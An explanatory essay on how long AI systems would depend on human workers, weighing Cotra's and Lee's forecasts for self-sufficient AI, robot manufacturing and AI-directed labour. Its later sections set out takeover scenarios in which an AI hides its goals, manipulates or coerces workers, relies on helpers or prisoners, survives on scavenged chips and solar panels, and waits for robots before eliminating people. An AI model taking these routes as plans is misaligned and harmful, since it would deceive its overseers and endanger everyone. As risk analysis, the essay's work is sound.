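If people still did even a few essential tasks, AI systems would depend on those people. Ajeya Cotra thinks this dependence will more likely than not end within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. While the dependence lasts, an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to keep people alive, but it might be able to take control of them.

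### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, and replace every part that wore out. At first they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. To grow further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over the long run they would also need new sources of energy and materials, and ways to cope with geomagnetic storms and the pollution from their own industry.

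Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems are already doing as well as what they could do. Suppose AI could run every power plant, but companies still employed people for the physical work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed.

She deliberately includes deployment in her forecast because she expects companies to automate this work soon after AI can do it, and she wants to expose any disagreement about that. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and they could take over the work of slower suppliers. Such fast adoption is plausible for research and chip design, but less plausible for the rest of the supply chain, where TSMC takes two to three years to build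 a new fab and a company that wanted to replace ASML would have to replace or win over its 5,100 suppliers.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence sets out three milestones on the way to full automation. Each depends on what would happen if people stopped working in a given field.

| Milestone | Effect of removing all the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls steeply, but machines still produce something |
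| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AI were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people, so farming has not reached adequacy. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows a computer down.

Even after reaching adequacy in making AI hardware, AI systems would be self-sufficient only if they could replace chips as fast as they wore out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a processor lasts about five to seven years. Epoch AI forecasts that companies will have sold the equivalent of 60 million H100s by the end of 2026, including about 40 million that year. If chips last six years, keeping 60 million in use takes 10 million replacements a year, or a quarter of 2026's output. If production without people ran at only a tenth of the 2026 level, it could sustain 24 million, which might be enough for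 the AI systems to survive but not to grow.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist by January 2031 and is more likely than not to exist by January 2036. She writes that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

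Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips. She thinks self-sufficiency would then depend mainly on putting AI to work in enough places and building enough robots. She told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any expert at remote work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and might take over its own production within a year or two.

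AI systems would probably depend on people for more than a year or two unless robot factories had already expanded a lot. Cotra accepts that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Denain and Rivière found that even after a surge in demand, robot makers would need about three years to reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That is only a little slower than Denain and Rivière's figures imply. If factories made 3 million humanoids in 2030 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2035 and a billion in 2038, about seven and ten years after the surge began. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore come before mass production, while engineers try to build a robot that matches the human body.

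Lee expects the delay to come more from machines' durability and cost than from AI's mental abilities, which he has said could be good enough within ten years. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, and nobody knows how to manufacture a machine that does the same. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

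Self-sufficient AI would still be possible if robots wore out quickly, but factories would have to make more of them. Factories that produce 3 million robots a year can sustain a population of 30 million if each robot lasts ten years, but only 3 million if each lasts one. The robot tests described earlier mostly support Cotra's view that control is the bigger obstacle, but they were too short to measure wear.

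Lee also expects companies to stop just short of full automation, because hiring a person for the last 1–5% of a job usually costs less than buying a humanoid robot. The last few odd jobs at each mine or warehouse may never be worth automating, even if a robot could do them. This is his best argument against Cotra's assumption that companies will use AI wherever it works.

Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn many odd jobs at once, just as language models learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training. Companies are already collecting data on such jobs. One AI lab offers free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs to record them for training robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. If this training works, a company could buy one robot for all the odd jobs at a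 site, which would be much easier to justify than a separate machine for each.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly AI could invent something better than robots. Cotra thinks that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research leading to microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. These machines could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and AI might eventually run inside them. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone can make such things build machines or run AI software. The research would also need many rounds of slow experiments. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, and there is little evidence to test that judgment against.

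Both forecasts look too confident. For Cotra to be right, AI research, robot production and adoption must all go quickly. She expects AI to reach supremacy in research around 2031, so three years to expand robot production and two for adoption would use up all the time to 2036. Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of success within 20 years, which requires great confidence that the engineering can't be sped up. If AI matched people's mental abilities within ten years, it would have another ten to work on motors, hands and repairs.

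Lee says he would change his mind if humanoid robots became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair at a faster rate than he expects. The number of humanoid robots is already rising quickly, but there is much less public evidence about repairs. Cotra would also look at how much companies have automated the AI supply chain, using any kind of robot.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. For example, one could ask how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow instructions.

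She guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of the world's output. The same share of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would be about 30 million. The true number could be lower, because much of the money goes to chipmakers' profits and well-paid engineers. It could be higher, because a power grid or port that serves everyone can't run with 1% of its staff.

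AI may need these people's manual labor for longer than it needs their expertise. Workers could wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hopes people would refuse.

*Teleoperated Humans* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a mild version of this. Kaufman asked an AI system to get his music app into Apple's Mac App Store. It worked out the steps, changed the software and told him which buttons to click, while he registered as a developer and filmed himself whistling. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt, although he had never published there before.

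Kaufman expects AI systems to be best at directing people in jobs where the movements are fairly simple, timing is not critical and employers pay mainly for knowledge. Electricians, mechanics and healthcare technicians fit, and apprentices already learn such trades under an expert's supervision. Novices might do 90% of a job and leave the rest to professionals. He expects heating and air-conditioning repair to change first, because it often needs no licence, and surgery much later. Driving shows the limits of the method, since satellite navigation can tell drivers where to go but an AI could not safely talk a first-time driver through a busy junction.

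The same limits apply in a chip factory, where AI could plan the repair of an EUV machine but would still need skilled technicians to carry it out.

AI systems hire few people directly so far. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for tasks that the agents can't do. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a researcher examined 779 of the site's listings and found 87% labeled as posted by humans and 9% as posted by AI agents, though nobody can verify the labels. About half the jobs needed a physical body. In one, a Hungarian artist offered $70 for someone to spend two hours in Budapest holding up a sign that said an AI had hired them.

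Forethought estimates that AI-directed labour could eventually raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced people:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Better instructions for each worker | About 2-fold |
| Better-run companies | About 3-fold |
| Office workers moving to manual jobs | About 2-fold |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down. The estimate for individual workers comes from studies in which the best people in a company produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The estimate for companies comes from a comparison in which the top firms were about three times as productive as the average.

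Tenfold is probably too high for the parts of industry that AI depends on most. The best companies often have better equipment as well as better management, and instructions through an earpiece can't supply equipment. In a fab, the machines limit output. By Dylan Patel's figures, an EUV machine already runs 90% of the time, so perfect maintenance would raise its output by only 11%. AI direction could help more on building sites, where crews do most of the work by hand.

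Better direction would also reduce the number of people AI needs. Only the first two gains raise output per worker, by a combined factor of six. If AI needs 30 million people now, it could then get the same output with 5 million, and robots could replace many of those 5 million.

Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots might then need only a few thousand people for the leftover tasks. He thought not, because those tasks are spread over so many places. His guess for a society run by AI through people was tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the number. Keeping one person on site day and night takes at least four full-time workers, so if each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers needed this, those suppliers alone would need more than 20,000 people. A few thousand seems too few unless AI greatly simplifies the supply chain or robots can handle nearly every surprise. But 20,000 is far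 below Lee's guess, and staffing scattered sites is unlikely by itself to require tens of millions of people if robots can do most of the ordinary work.

### What dependence protects against

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep going without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing.

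A catastrophe could leave AI systems without the workers they depend on even if many people survived. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. If it killed at random, about nine of the 90,557 employees at the chipmaker TSMC would survive.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would probably destroy itself too, since power plants would stop and nobody would replace worn-out chips. A very capable AI might believe it could learn to do all this work alone, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than one lying about its goals.

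That last protection is weaker than it sounds, because if companies automate fabs and power plants for profit, AI systems will gain the skills openly and with approval. The argument also applies only to an AI that cares about the long term. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, but that people do sometimes commit murder-suicide.

In online debates about AI takeover, some people argue that an AI could survive with far less than today's industry. They imagine that everyone has died, leaving one very capable AI on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots that it controls. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy of the AI. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and well-cooled chips might last for decades.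 In that time the AI could develop a simpler way to make chips, such as drawing the patterns with beams of electrons. This is far slower than EUV lithography, but the machines are much easier to build, so the AI could make up for their slowness by filling warehouses with them.

Sceptics reply that the grid would fail within days or weeks, and that robots, chips and panels depend on long supply chains for spare parts. Grid failure is the lesser problem if the AI has its own solar power. A server with eight H100s draws about 14 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. Powering it around the clock would take roughly 200 rooftop panels and a set of batteries, which robots could gather from a few streets. On Damon Binder's assumptions, one such server could direct many robots.

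Spare parts are a bigger problem. The number of robots can grow only if each one helps to build more than one replacement before it breaks down. If a robot lasts a year, and building another from scrap takes two years of one robot's work, their numbers shrink. Robots built from scrap would probably also be less reliable than the originals. An AI with a few thousand good robots, a stock of parts and plenty of time might manage it, but today's robots aren't good enough, since they still struggle to tidy an unfamiliar living room. Even a capable AI would be taking an enormous risk by trying this, and an unnecessary one if it could wait.

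An AI could also take power without replacing people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes ruling a world without people, which requires independent robots, from ruling over people, which does not. Cotra also thinks that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical tasks for them. The systems might manipulate or force people into building the robots that would later replace human workers.

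AI Impacts doubts that an AI could win over everyone whose skills it needs, because they are spread across the world. But an AI that controlled their employers or governments could keep paying them, without having to persuade most of them of anything. A quartz miner in North Carolina or a technician in Taiwan already works for wages, with little say in how anyone uses the chips they help make.

These workers would still have some power if they knew what was happening and could act together. If chip workers went on strike, AI could not expand, but existing chips would keep running for years. Power workers could shut down data centres immediately, but on a shared grid they might also cut off homes and hospitals unless they could disconnect the data centres separately.

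This power shrinks as AI needs fewer people. Millions of workers in many countries would be hard to coerce, and some would probably resist or raise the alarm. Cotra worries about when thousands or hundreds are enough, because an AI could then rely on a small group of willing helpers or prisoners. Even before that, dependence on people may only postpone the danger of extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had lost control they would probably never regain it, so an AI could wait and let them keep the electricity on until its robots were ready.
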